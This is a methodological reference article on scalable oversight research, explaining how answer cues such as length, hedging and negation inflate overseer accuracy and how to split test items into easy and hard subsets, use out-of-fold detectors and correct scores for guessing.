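# Reporting overseer accuracy separately on items with and without detectable cues

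## What is overseer accuracy, and how can cues inflate it?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker system may be a person or a smaller AI model. Developers train current models partly on human judgements of their output, and those judgements lose their value once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Proposed remedies include debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and critique, in which a model points out flaws in an answer before someone rules on it.

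An overseer is the person or model that judges whether an AI's answer is correct (many papers say "judge"). Overseer accuracy is the share of items on which the overseer's verdict matches the known correct label. Researchers measure it to find out whether a remedy works.

Measuring an overseer's accuracy requires someone who knows the correct labels. Researchers worry about AI systems that know more than anyone who could check them, but in that situation nobody could mark the overseer either. Experiments therefore use easier tasks for which the labels are known. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Non-experts use a model to do a task that they could not do reliably alone, and experts, who are not involved until the end, mark the result.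 The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

Because experts are expensive, Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests instead. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story, but they could talk to a model about it. Without the model, four of the five participants averaged 49%. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 89%, because the design requires overseers who lack something the model can supply. Across this task and a second one based on exam questions, participants scored up to 36 percentage points higher with the model than they did without it.

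*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer keys and also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models. That made it cheap to run nine tasks of 128 questions each. Some studies still need the expert. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model in writing software requirements, which have no answer key.

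### Two formats

Most experiments use one of two formats. In the choice format, the overseer sees a question with one correct and one wrong answer and picks between them. Kenton and colleagues made such items from ordinary multiple-choice tests by keeping the correct option and one randomly drawn wrong option. In the verdict format, the overseer sees a single answer and says whether it is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the verdict format, with a weaker model judging a stronger model's proposed answer, because it resembles training, where a developer needs a reward for each individual answer.

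If half the answers in a verdict test are correct, guessing yields 50% in either format. The balance matters because an overseer who accepts every answer scores well when most answers are correct. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe a hypothetical protocol in which the AI picks whichever answer it likes and the overseer always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this overseer would score above 90% without evaluating any answers. They conclude that accuracy is the wrong measure and propose comparing the reward an AI earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood. Researchers who keep accuracy can fix this particular problem by making half the answers wrong, but a competent model will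 not produce enough wrong answers on its own.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Multiple-choice exam questions come with wrong options, but mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about a report usually come with only a correct answer. A model could answer these freely, but free answers are hard to mark. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a single correct point has too many paraphrases to list. Expert markers are slow and do not always agree. For one of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians arrived at the answer in the official key.

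It is far cheaper to start from an answer that everyone accepts and spoil it, since whoever makes the change already knows the label. Builders of oversight tests do this in various ways:

- Kenton and colleagues turned chains of logical reasoning into wrong ones by negating statements, so that "is" became "is not" and the reverse. For school mathematics they had a model write 32 short programs per problem and took as the wrong answer one whose result differed from the key.
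- Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert an error into a worked solution, then reviewed and revised the result by hand. For a set of hard science questions, experts also rewrote most of the model's drafts to make the errors subtler.
- Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude brainstorm plausible misunderstandings of a problem, draft at least three wrong solutions and polish the best.
- For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers wrote 100 pairs of correct and incorrect statements by hand, on subjects such as mirror life that few laypeople know.

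Corrupting a solution so that its final answer is wrong can be difficult. Recchia and colleagues began one dataset with 187 worked solutions and ended with 95 usable items, and in four of those the corrupted solution still reached the right final answer by chance.

A second difficulty, more important here, is that the correct and wrong answers often have different origins. A textbook author wrote the correct one to explain something, while a language model wrote the wrong one under instructions to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues anticipated this problem in their prompt, which tells Claude to check for anything that makes the wrong solution stand out in style, such as extra information in brackets, and to match the layout of the correct solution. It also tells Claude to keep the faulty step in place, because a reader might notice a gap and infer that the solution is wrong, and to avoid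 absurd results, such as a negative height. These instructions are sensible, but they do not guarantee that the wrong solution will be free of such cues.

### An item in full

Suppose that a city's engineers have written a 60-page report on a footbridge that the city closed. An experimenter builds this item from it:

- Question: According to the report, what damage led the city to close the footbridge?
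- Correct answer: Inspectors found that water had corroded the cables where they enter the anchor blocks.
- Wrong answer: Inspectors found that water had corroded the handrail bolts (specifically, 14 of the 32 bolts on the north side), which may have posed a potential risk to pedestrians.

In this example, the report discusses the cables on page 41 and lists the handrail bolts among routine repairs on page 17. An overseer who does the job properly finds both passages and checks which damage the engineers link to the closure. She sees both answers in the choice format, but in the verdict format she sees only one and must decide whether it is right.

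The second answer is false only because the builder replaced the cables with the handrail bolts. The other differences are incidental. The wrong answer has 28 words to the correct one's 14, hedges twice (with "may" and "potential"), and includes a bolt count in brackets that nobody asked for. Suppose a stranger sees the two answers without the question or the report. She has already seen a few dozen such pairs, knows which answer was wrong in each, and has noticed that the wrong ones tend to be long and fussy. She picks the short answer and is right, although she knows nothing about the bridge.

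A more careful builder would have written, "Inspectors found that water had corroded the bolts where the handrail meets the deck." This sentence also has 14 words, with the same construction and no brackets, so the stranger's trick no longer works. She might still reason that corroded cables are more likely to close a bridge than corroded handrail bolts, which raises the question of whether that is cheating.

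For ordinary exams, researchers distinguish worthless shortcuts from reasonable inferences based on the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options may choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a worthless shortcut. Or it may infer that the question is about recycling and answer that, which is close to what the exam was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues on similar grounds that a high score from the options alone does not by itself prove a test faulty. An oversight test on a long document is stricter because it is meant to measure whether the overseer can check an answer against the document. An overseer who guesses well from general knowledge of the subject has skipped that check, and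 so has one who guesses by counting words.

### Cue, detector and full input

A cue is a feature of an item that makes it possible to predict the correct verdict without doing the work the test is meant to require. Much of the literature calls this an "artifact". The full input is everything the experiment gives the overseer, which here means the report, the question and the answer or answers, along with any debate or critique. A partial-input detector, or detector for short, is a classifier, a model or a person that predicts the label from only part of the full input. The stranger with the two answers is a detector, and so is a one-line program that picks the shorter answer. A detector without the report cannot do the checking, so if it beats chance, something other than checking must explain its success.

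Detectors beat chance on well-known tests. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They reduced each answer to six numbers, including its length, its count of negations and its rate of hedging words, and fitted a simple statistical classifier to them. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the signal came from negation; without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper's companion page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be innocent, since the natural reply to a misconception is often "No", but the cue still raises the classifier's accuracy.

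The TruthfulQA team released this version to remove an earlier shortcut. As *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains, they chose wrong answers similar in format and length to the correct ones where they could. Chandak and colleagues still reached 83% accuracy with a small language model trained on the answers alone.

The same researchers suspect that wrong answers written by language models make the problem worse. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, their detector scored 39% against a chance level of 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, it scored 41% against a chance level of 10%. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is still a concern for oversight research, where language models write many of the wrong answers.

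### Why a cue belongs to the set

Answer length is a cue only when, across the whole set of items, long answers are more often correct or more often wrong than short ones. The direction can change from one set to the next. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot invented facts, Namjoo and colleagues found that wrong answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so choosing the shorter answer usually works. In TruthfulQA, the true answers run slightly longer and hedge slightly more, so an overseer who kept choosing short answers would do worse.

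This is why nobody can find a cue by inspecting one item, however suspicious it looks. Suppose the footbridge item is one of 100 items in the choice format. If the wrong answer is longer in 50 of them, a detector that always picks the shorter answer scores 50%, and the brackets and bolt counts in the footbridge item are not a cue. If the wrong answer is longer in 80, the same detector scores 80%, even though the footbridge item is unchanged.

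The detector also sorts the items into an easy subset, which it labels correctly, and a hard subset, which it labels wrongly. Researchers first made this division for tests of language inference. In the second of the two imaginary sets, the easy subset has 80 items, including the footbridge. The hard subset has the 20 items in which the correct answer is the longer one, so the cue points to the wrong answer. "Easy" and "hard" describe only the detector's results, so an easy item may still rest on a very obscure passage, and a hard one may be obvious to anyone who opens the report.

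Suppose an overseer with the full input scores 82% on those 100 items. She could have reached that score by opening every report and checking every answer, making 18 mistakes, or by choosing the shorter answer nearly every time and occasionally looking something up. A researcher who wants to know whether she could supervise a stronger system needs to know how much of that 82% would remain without the cues.

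## How are items divided into an easy and a hard subset?

The division comes from 2018 research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either.

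For the two best-known collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailment hypothesis was that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one was that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for any of them. Workers who write many hypotheses fall into habits. They drop details to make an entailment, add a purpose to make a neutral sentence and use "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction. People who build oversight tests by introducing errors into correct answers can fall into similar habits.

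To measure how much the habits revealed about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. They gave it the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

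They then put every test item that fastText had labelled correctly into an Easy subset and every other item into a Hard one. Three of the strongest models of the time, known as DAM, ESIM and DIIN, took the whole test with both sentences in view. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | SNLI, full | SNLI, hard | SNLI, easy | MultiNLI, full | MultiNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
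| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

The MultiNLI columns cover test items from the same genres as the training data. Scores on items from other genres were all within one point of these. All three models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones, and the gaps between models were wider on the hard items. DIIN beat DAM by 1.8 points on the full SNLI test, by 1.0 on the easy items and by 3.3 on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, its lead was 2.3 points on the easy items and 8.3 on the hard ones.

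### The full score as a weighted mean

Every item belongs to exactly one subset, so the three scores are tied together:

full accuracy = (easy share × easy accuracy) + (hard share × hard accuracy)

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, report 6,563 easy items (66.8%) and 3,261 hard ones (33.2%) for SNLI. Weighting DIIN's easy and hard scores by these shares gives its full score in the table: 0.668 × 93.4 + 0.332 × 72.7 = 86.5. The easy share is the detector's accuracy, which is why 66.8% is so close to fastText's 67.0%.

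The formula shows that a full score is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard items as well as on the model. If DIIN's accuracy on each kind of item stayed the same, its full score would rise to 91.3% on a test with 90% easy items and fall to 78.9% on a test with 30% easy items.

Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. DAM's two subset scores combine to 84.8%, which matches the published 84.7% allowing for rounding. ESIM's combine to 85.5%, but the table gives 85.8%. Rounding can't explain that difference, so one of ESIM's three scores is probably slightly wrong. When a paper omits the counts, a reader can estimate the share of easy items by subtracting the hard score from the full score and dividing the result by the difference between the easy and hard scores. For DIIN on MultiNLI, this is 12.9 divided by 23.5, or about 55%.

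### Choosing what the detector sees

To apply the split to an overseer, a researcher first decides what to hide from the detector, which should be the part of each item that the overseer is supposed to consult. Gururangan and colleagues hid the premise. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues hid the images and videos in tests of visual understanding. For the footbridge item, the researcher hides the 60-page report.

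The researcher also has to choose whether to give the detector only the two answers or the question as well. With the answers alone, it can pick up length, hedging and stray brackets. With the question, it can also pick up which answer fits the wording, and a detector built on a language model can use general knowledge about why cities close bridges. If the experiment is meant to measure checking against the report, the detector should get the question, so that it can also pick up items that general knowledge would settle. The two detectors will produce different subsets, so researchers who publish a split need to state which one they used. Neither detector should be given debates or critiques, since these often quote the hidden document.

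The detector should also be a different model from the overseer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested language models on an exam for Ukrainian judges with four options per question. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer with the questions hidden, removed the items it could guess, and reported results from other models. On the remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the questions hidden, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because his filter also kept items that Haiku had missed by bad luck. An overseer that is also the detector is at the same disadvantage on the hard subset, because that subset contains only items it could not guess.

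A detector can also learn patterns that come only from how the data is stored. In the data files of *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a test for models that judge answers, the better answer is always answer A. A detector trained on the unshuffled files would soon learn to always choose A and score 100%, so no items would be classed as hard. Shuffling the order of the answers before training prevents this.

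### Out-of-fold predictions

Gururangan and colleagues could train fastText on SNLI's separate training set, which has about 550,000 items. Oversight experiments seldom have a comparable training set. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used 128 questions per task. A researcher with a set that small has to train the detector on the test items. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score on those items. Every item would then count as easy, even in a set with no cues.

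The solution is to use out-of-fold predictions, meaning that the prediction for each item comes from a detector that did not train on it:

1. Divide the items into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a detector on four of the folds, with the correct labels.
3. Have it predict the labels in the fifth fold.
4. Start again with an untrained detector and hold out a different fold, until each fold has had its turn.

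In the choice format, the detector can rate each answer separately and pick the one with the higher rating. scikit-learn recommends five or ten cross-validation folds for most purposes. It also warns that the predictions come from several models, so their pooled accuracy is not a proper estimate of how one model would do on new data. This matters little for sorting items, which requires only one prediction per item from a model that wasn't trained on it.

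The procedure takes little compute. Brown and colleagues ran it with five folds in about 36 minutes on one processor. They applied it to VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos with 5,130 questions. Their detector was Qwen2-7B, a small language model that saw the text but not the videos. It scored 24.7 before training and 42.7 on its out-of-fold predictions, so it had learned a good deal from patterns in the other questions and answers.

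#### Keeping versions together

Dividing items into folds at random is not enough when some of them are near copies, because a detector can then classify an item using its near copy instead of cues. In the verdict format, the footbridge question yields two items, a correct answer about the cables and a wrong answer about the handrail bolts. Suppose the cables answer is in the training folds and the bolts answer is in the held-out fold. A detector that relies on resemblance will label the bolts answer correct because the two share most of their opening words, and so put it in the hard subset. A more flexible detector might learn that each question has one correct and one wrong version, label the bolts answer wrong, and so put it in the easy subset.

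The remedy is to keep all versions of a question in one fold. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes plain, polished and padded versions of its items, and each record carries the identifier of the plain original, so researchers can use it to group the versions. Questions about the same document should usually stay together too. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about one scene in the same fold, the score of a simpler detector, which used hand-picked features, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. A baseline that used only the frequency of answers scored 34.0, so nearly half of the detector's lead over it came from having seen other questions about the same scene. Qwen2-7B's gain from training fell only slightly, from 17.9 points to 17.0. Brown and colleagues advise reporting results both with and without this grouping.

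Keeping versions together also avoids a less obvious error. Suppose a researcher has 100 answers, half of them correct, and holds out one at a time. When she holds out a correct answer, 49 correct and 50 wrong ones remain. A detector that has found no cues predicts the more common label, "wrong", and is mistaken. When she holds out a wrong answer, the majority is reversed and the detector is mistaken again, so it scores 0% and all 100 items go into the hard subset.

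Ordinary classifiers show a milder form of this. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) fed random data to a standard statistical classifier, holding out one item at a time. The classifier averaged 0.23 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The error disappeared when every fold had exactly the same balance of labels. If each question has one correct and one wrong version, putting both in the same fold guarantees that balance.

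Brown and colleagues also offer a test for leaks in a detector's features. The researcher scrambles the labels of the held-out items and computes the features again. If any feature changes, the detector had access to the labels.

### Labelling and reporting

The researcher should divide the items into easy and hard subsets before looking at the overseer's verdicts. Many choices affect the split, including the type of detector, the number of folds and the random settings used in training. Someone who has already seen the verdicts can keep adjusting these choices, perhaps without meaning to, until the score on the hard subset looks good.

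The overseer should not see the labels either. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a study of machine-written school test questions, drew some questions at random and chose others because an automatic evaluator had failed them. Similarly, the models that judged the questions were not told which were which. The study reports results for each question type with the number of items and a 95% interval. An overseer's two accuracies need the same details, because the hard subset is often small.

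### A worked test set

Suppose a test has 1,000 items in the choice format. In 400 of them, a cue completely gives away the correct answer, and the other 600 have no cue. The detector gets all 400 cued items right, but it can only guess on the other 600 and gets half of them right. The overseer, who has the full input, gets all 400 cued items right and 70% of the other 600.

| Items | Number | Detector right | Overseer right |
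|---|---|---|---|
| With a decisive cue | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Without a cue | 600 | 300 | 420 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 820 |

The overseer's accuracy on all 1,000 items is 82%. The easy subset contains the 700 items that the detector got right, which are the 400 with a cue and 300 on which it guessed correctly. If the detector's lucky guesses are unrelated to which items the overseer gets right, she is right on all 400 items with a cue and 210 of the other 300, so her easy score is 610 out of 700, or 87.1%. The hard subset contains the remaining 300 items, and she is right on 210 of them, or 70%. Weighting the two scores by subset size gives the full score of 82% (0.7 × 87.1 + 0.3 × 70).

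Of the 700 easy items, 300 (43%) carry no cue, so a researcher who knew only the detector's results might overestimate how many items carry cues. For the same reason, the overseer's easy score of 87.1% is lower than her accuracy on items with cues, which is 100%. Her hard score equals her accuracy on items without cues, but only because no cue in this set points to the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues warned that hard items may contain artifacts of their own. Both scores also include the overseer's guesses, so they need a correction before anyone uses them to measure skill.

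The hard score in this set is also less certain than the easy score. The 95% interval, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for percentages, runs from 84.5% to 89.4% for the easy score and from 64.6% to 74.9% for the hard score. A test of only 100 items in the same proportions would have 30 hard items, and 21 correct verdicts on them would give an interval from 52% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether the overseer is very good or little better than chance on hard items.

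Suppose the researcher skips the out-of-fold step and the detector memorizes most of the items, getting 540 of the 600 without cues right. It would appear to solve 94% of the test from cues, although only 40% can be solved that way. The easy subset would grow to 940 items, more than half of them without a cue, and the overseer's easy score would drop to 82.8%. Only 60 hard items would remain, so her 70% score on them would have an interval from 57% to 80%. A researcher would easily notice memorization that left no hard items, but could miss it if the detector had memorized only part of the set.

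A researcher can also raise the reported accuracy by choosing a split after seeing the verdicts. Suppose she runs the detector ten times and its guesses on the 600 items differ each time. The verdicts stay the same, but the overseer's accuracy on the ten hard subsets would typically range from about 67% to about 73%. Reporting only the best run would add three points to the result.

### Reducing the luck

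A classifier can predict an item's label by luck, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of a cue, but repeated predictions sometimes give stronger evidence. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) examines AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on different random portions of a dataset. It scores each item by the share of correct predictions from the classifiers that did not train on it, removes the items with the highest scores, and repeats the process on the rest. A researcher who wants to keep all the items can use the same scores to sort them, counting an item as easy only if, say, at least nine out of ten of those classifiers predict its label.

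Ovcharov tested Haiku on each set of four options eight times, changing the order of the options. He removed an item if Haiku chose correctly at least five times, which would happen on 2.7% of items with random guessing. Haiku chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, compared with about 0.2 items expected by chance.

His threshold of five correct answers out of eight would not work with two options, because random guessing would reach it on 36% of items. The researcher would have to require seven, which guessing reaches on 3.5%. Two answers also have only two possible orders, so a model that always responds to the same input in the same way gives at most two separate results, however often the researcher asks. With any number of options, repetition also cannot rule out luck when a detector has a fixed but useless preference, such as favouring answers that mention a number.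 If that preference happens to pick the right answer to an item, it will do so every time.

### Sorting by known patterns

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the training data for phrases that usually go with one label. They then divided test items by whether the phrases in each item agreed with its correct label, rather than by whether a detector got the item right. A phrase could have up to three words, with gaps between them, and had to occur in at least 50 training items. For SNLI, more than 80% of those items had to share a label. "Nobody", for example, goes with contradiction 99.7% of the time.

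An item is easy under this definition if every listed phrase in it points to the correct label. In one easy item, the premise has two cats playing on a bed and the hypothesis has dogs playing there. Both listed phrases in the hypothesis usually go with contradiction, the correct label. An item is hard if every listed phrase in it points to a wrong label. In one hard item, the premise mentions a bare-chested man and the hypothesis a gentleman with no chest hair who wrangles his way through a toilet seat. The word "no" points to contradiction and "his way" to neutral, but the correct label is entailment. Liu and colleagues left out items in which some listed phrases point to the correct label and others to a wrong one. Items without any listed phrase belong to neither subset.

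This makes the subsets much smaller. For SNLI, the paper reports 327 easy items and 1,760 hard ones. These numbers are almost certainly swapped, because phrases that match the label more than 80% of the time must produce far more easy items than hard ones. If so, 1,760 items are easy, 327 are hard, and nearly four fifths of the test set is in neither subset.

Every hard item now contains a misleading cue, so models score lower on the new hard subset than on the 2018 one. ESIM scored 75.2% on the 2018 subset and 68.2% on the new one. RoBERTa, a newer, stronger model, scored 82.7% and 75.8%. Both scored above 97% on the new easy subset. The full score is now a weighted mean of the scores on the easy items, the hard items, and the items that are neither. Solving for the missing third score gives about 91% for RoBERTa.

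A rule of this kind would divide the worked test set into 400 easy items, no hard items and 600 that are neither. The overseer would score 100% on the easy items and 70% on the other 600, which describes exactly what she did. A researcher would have to know the cue to get this result. For the footbridge item, the researcher could write a rule that the longer answer is wrong. The original version would then count as easy, and the careful builder's version would be neither, because both of its answers have 14 words.

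A trained detector doesn't need a list of cues and can combine many weak signals that nobody has thought of. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier limited to their phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 67.2% for fastText. Their phrase-based method also needs a lot of data. In an oversight test of 1,000 items, a phrase would have to appear in one item out of 20 to meet their minimum of 50.

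## How should the scores be corrected for guessing?

The overseer in the worked test set of 1,000 items scored 82% overall and 70% on the hard subset, but she would have scored about 50% on either by tossing a coin. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. If A is the accuracy and K is the number of options, then:

chance-corrected accuracy = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

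The numerator is how far the overseer's accuracy exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. With two options, the formula simplifies to 2A − 1. The overseer's overall accuracy of 82% becomes 0.64, her 87.1% on the easy subset becomes 0.74, and her 70% on the hard subset becomes 0.40. The overall score is still the weighted mean of the two subset scores.

The correction scales the uncertainty along with the score, so the 95% interval for her accuracy on hard items doubles in width and now runs from 0.29 to 0.50.

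Corrected scores also allow comparisons between tests with different numbers of options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used the formula to compare how well language models guess the answers to MMLU and MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues' detector scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. After correction, these scores become 0.19 and 0.34, so the second is nearly double the first. The models that Raman and colleagues prompted mostly did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even after correction. The choice of detector therefore affects which test appears to have more cues.

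### What the corrected score means

Suppose an overseer knows a share s of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Her accuracy is then A = s + (1 − s)/K, and solving for s gives the formula above. Under this assumption, an overall score of 0.64 means that she knew 640 answers and guessed the other 360, getting 180 right.

The correction is based on overseers either knowing an answer or guessing at random, but few work that way. On items with two options, an overseer who has only a hunch about each answer and is right 82% of the time gets a corrected score of 0.64, the same as one who knows 64% of the answers and guesses the rest. With more than two options, an overseer can also rule some out. If she eliminates two wrong options out of four and guesses between the others, she scores 50% on average, or 0.33 after correction, although she knows none of the answers.

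Raman and colleagues applied the same reasoning in reverse. They had models answer questions without seeing the options, then multiplied each score by 0.75 and added 0.25 to estimate the score with blind guessing among four options. Nearly every model scored higher than this estimate when it could see the options while reasoning. Blind guessing therefore poorly describes what a capable model does with a question it cannot answer. The corrected score is best read as showing where an overseer falls between a guesser and a perfect overseer, not as a count of the answers it knows.

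### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two people labelling the same items, has the same form:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. In an oversight test, the answer key takes the place of one person. If K labels appear equally often in the key, a label the overseer assigns at random has a 1 in K chance of matching it, however often she uses each label. Expected agreement is then 1/K, and kappa equals chance-corrected accuracy. The two measures can differ when some labels appear in the key more often than others, which happens easily in a hard subset.

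### Estimating the share of items with a cue

A detector can also be right by chance, so its accuracy needs the same correction. The derivations in the rest of this part and in the next are original to this reference, not taken from published work.

Suppose that a share c of the items has a decisive cue. The detector gets all of those right and guesses on the others, so its accuracy d is:

d = c + (1 − c)/K

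Solving for c gives (d − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which is the same formula as the chance correction. With two options, this simplifies to c = 2d − 1. The detector in the worked test set scored 70%, so c is 0.40, which matches the 400 items out of 1,000 that have a cue.

The estimate of c has twice the error of d, because the correction doubles d. A detector score of 70% on 1,000 items has a 95% interval from about 67% to 73%, so c could be between 0.34 and 0.46. On 100 items the range would be 0.21 to 0.56.

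Real cues are seldom decisive, so with two options c = 2d − 1 gives the share of items with a helpful cue minus the share with a misleading one. For example, a detector that scores 80% by always picking the shorter answer never guesses, but its c is 0.60 because length is helpful on 80 items out of 100 and misleading on 20. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier scored 68.9% on TruthfulQA, which gives c = 0.38. This does not mean that 38% of the answers can be identified from a cue, because some false answers also open with a negation.

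### The gain over the detector

A researcher could also compare the overseer with the detector directly, by putting d where the correction has 1/K:

gain over the detector = (A − d) / (1 − d)

The gain is 0 for an overseer who does no better than the detector and 1 for a perfect one. In the worked test set it is (0.82 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.40, the same as the overseer's chance-corrected accuracy on the hard subset. This follows from two features of the set. The overseer is right on every item with a cue, and her accuracy on the other items, h, is unrelated to the detector's luck. Then:

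1. Her overall accuracy is A = c + (1 − c)h.
2. The detector's accuracy is d = c + (1 − c)/K.
3. Subtracting gives A − d = (1 − c)(h − 1/K).
4. The detector's errors are 1 − d = (1 − c)(1 − 1/K).
5. Dividing the third line by the fourth gives (h − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

The detector flags every item with a cue, so the hard subset contains only items without one. The overseer's accuracy on this subset is therefore h, and the last line is h corrected for guessing.

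Now take a second overseer who ignores cues and gets 82% of every kind of item right. She and the first overseer have the same full score and face the same detector, so both have a gain of 0.40. Their hard scores are very different:

| Overseer | Errors on 700 easy items | Errors on 300 hard items | Gain over the detector | Chance-corrected hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every item with a cue | 90 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
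| 82% on every kind of item | 126 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Chance-corrected hard accuracy and the gain differ because they subtract different errors. With two options, chance-corrected hard accuracy is the number of hard items the overseer gets right minus the number of hard items she gets wrong, divided by the size of the hard subset. The gain has the same formula, except that it subtracts the number of easy items she gets wrong. The two are equal exactly when she makes as many errors on easy items as on hard ones.

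The first overseer errs only on items without a cue, and half of those items are in each subset, so her errors divide evenly. The second overseer makes 72 more errors on easy items than on hard ones because she errs on 18% of the 400 items with a cue. So if an overseer's chance-corrected hard score is above the gain, she got items wrong that a decisive cue would have settled. The gain understates her performance because it is measured from a floor of the detector's 700 correct answers, although she did not use the cues that produced them.

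Equal scores do not prove that the first overseer relied on cues, because she may have checked all 400 of those items against the documents and found them straightforward. A gain *above* the chance-corrected hard score means that she made more errors on hard items than on easy ones. If the excess is larger than chance would explain, one of the assumptions has failed, perhaps because some cues are misleading or because her guesses resemble the detector's.

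Small tests make the comparison unreliable. Even if all of an overseer's 180 errors were on items without a cue, chance alone could separate the two scores by about 0.09 in a test of 1,000 items. In a test of 100 items it could separate them by about 0.28, more than the mismatch in the table.

### When guessing does not score 1/K

The correction for the hard subset assumes that a guesser scores 1/K there. This holds for random guesses, which are independent of the detector, but not for an overseer who follows the cue that the detector found. With two options, if the overseer and the detector both always pick the shorter answer, the hard subset contains exactly the items on which the shorter answer is wrong. The overseer then scores 0%, and her chance-corrected accuracy is −1, the lowest possible score. An overseer who picks the shorter answer half the time and guesses at random otherwise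 scores 25%, which is −0.50 after correction.

The effect appears on a real test, the ARC Challenge Set of school science questions. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) introduced the set, which contains questions that two simple programs both answered wrongly. One program searched a collection of texts for sentences resembling the question and each option. The other measured how often words in the question and in each option occur near each other. The programs scored 1.02% and 2.03% on the set, compared with 25.02% for guessing. They scored above zero only because the scoring gave partial credit for ties.

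The researchers then ran the search program on a different collection of texts. It scored 20.26%, still below chance by more than the 2.5-point margin of error. They suggest that some of the same wrong options appeared in both collections and misled the program both times. Most of the other systems they tested began with a similar search and scored between 23% and 28%, and the researchers attribute these low scores partly to that search. A reader who took 25% as the score of a system with no ability would conclude that the search program had negative ability, although it answered 62.55% of the remaining questions correctly.

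Language models can share a detector's weaknesses in less obvious ways. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to remove the easy items from four tests, basing the filter on each of 18 language models in turn and testing all 18 on the remaining items. A model scored much worse when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, even though the researchers trained the two copies separately. They also suggest that the weakest models may fall below chance on some filtered sets because they use the same simple rules as the classifiers inside the filter.

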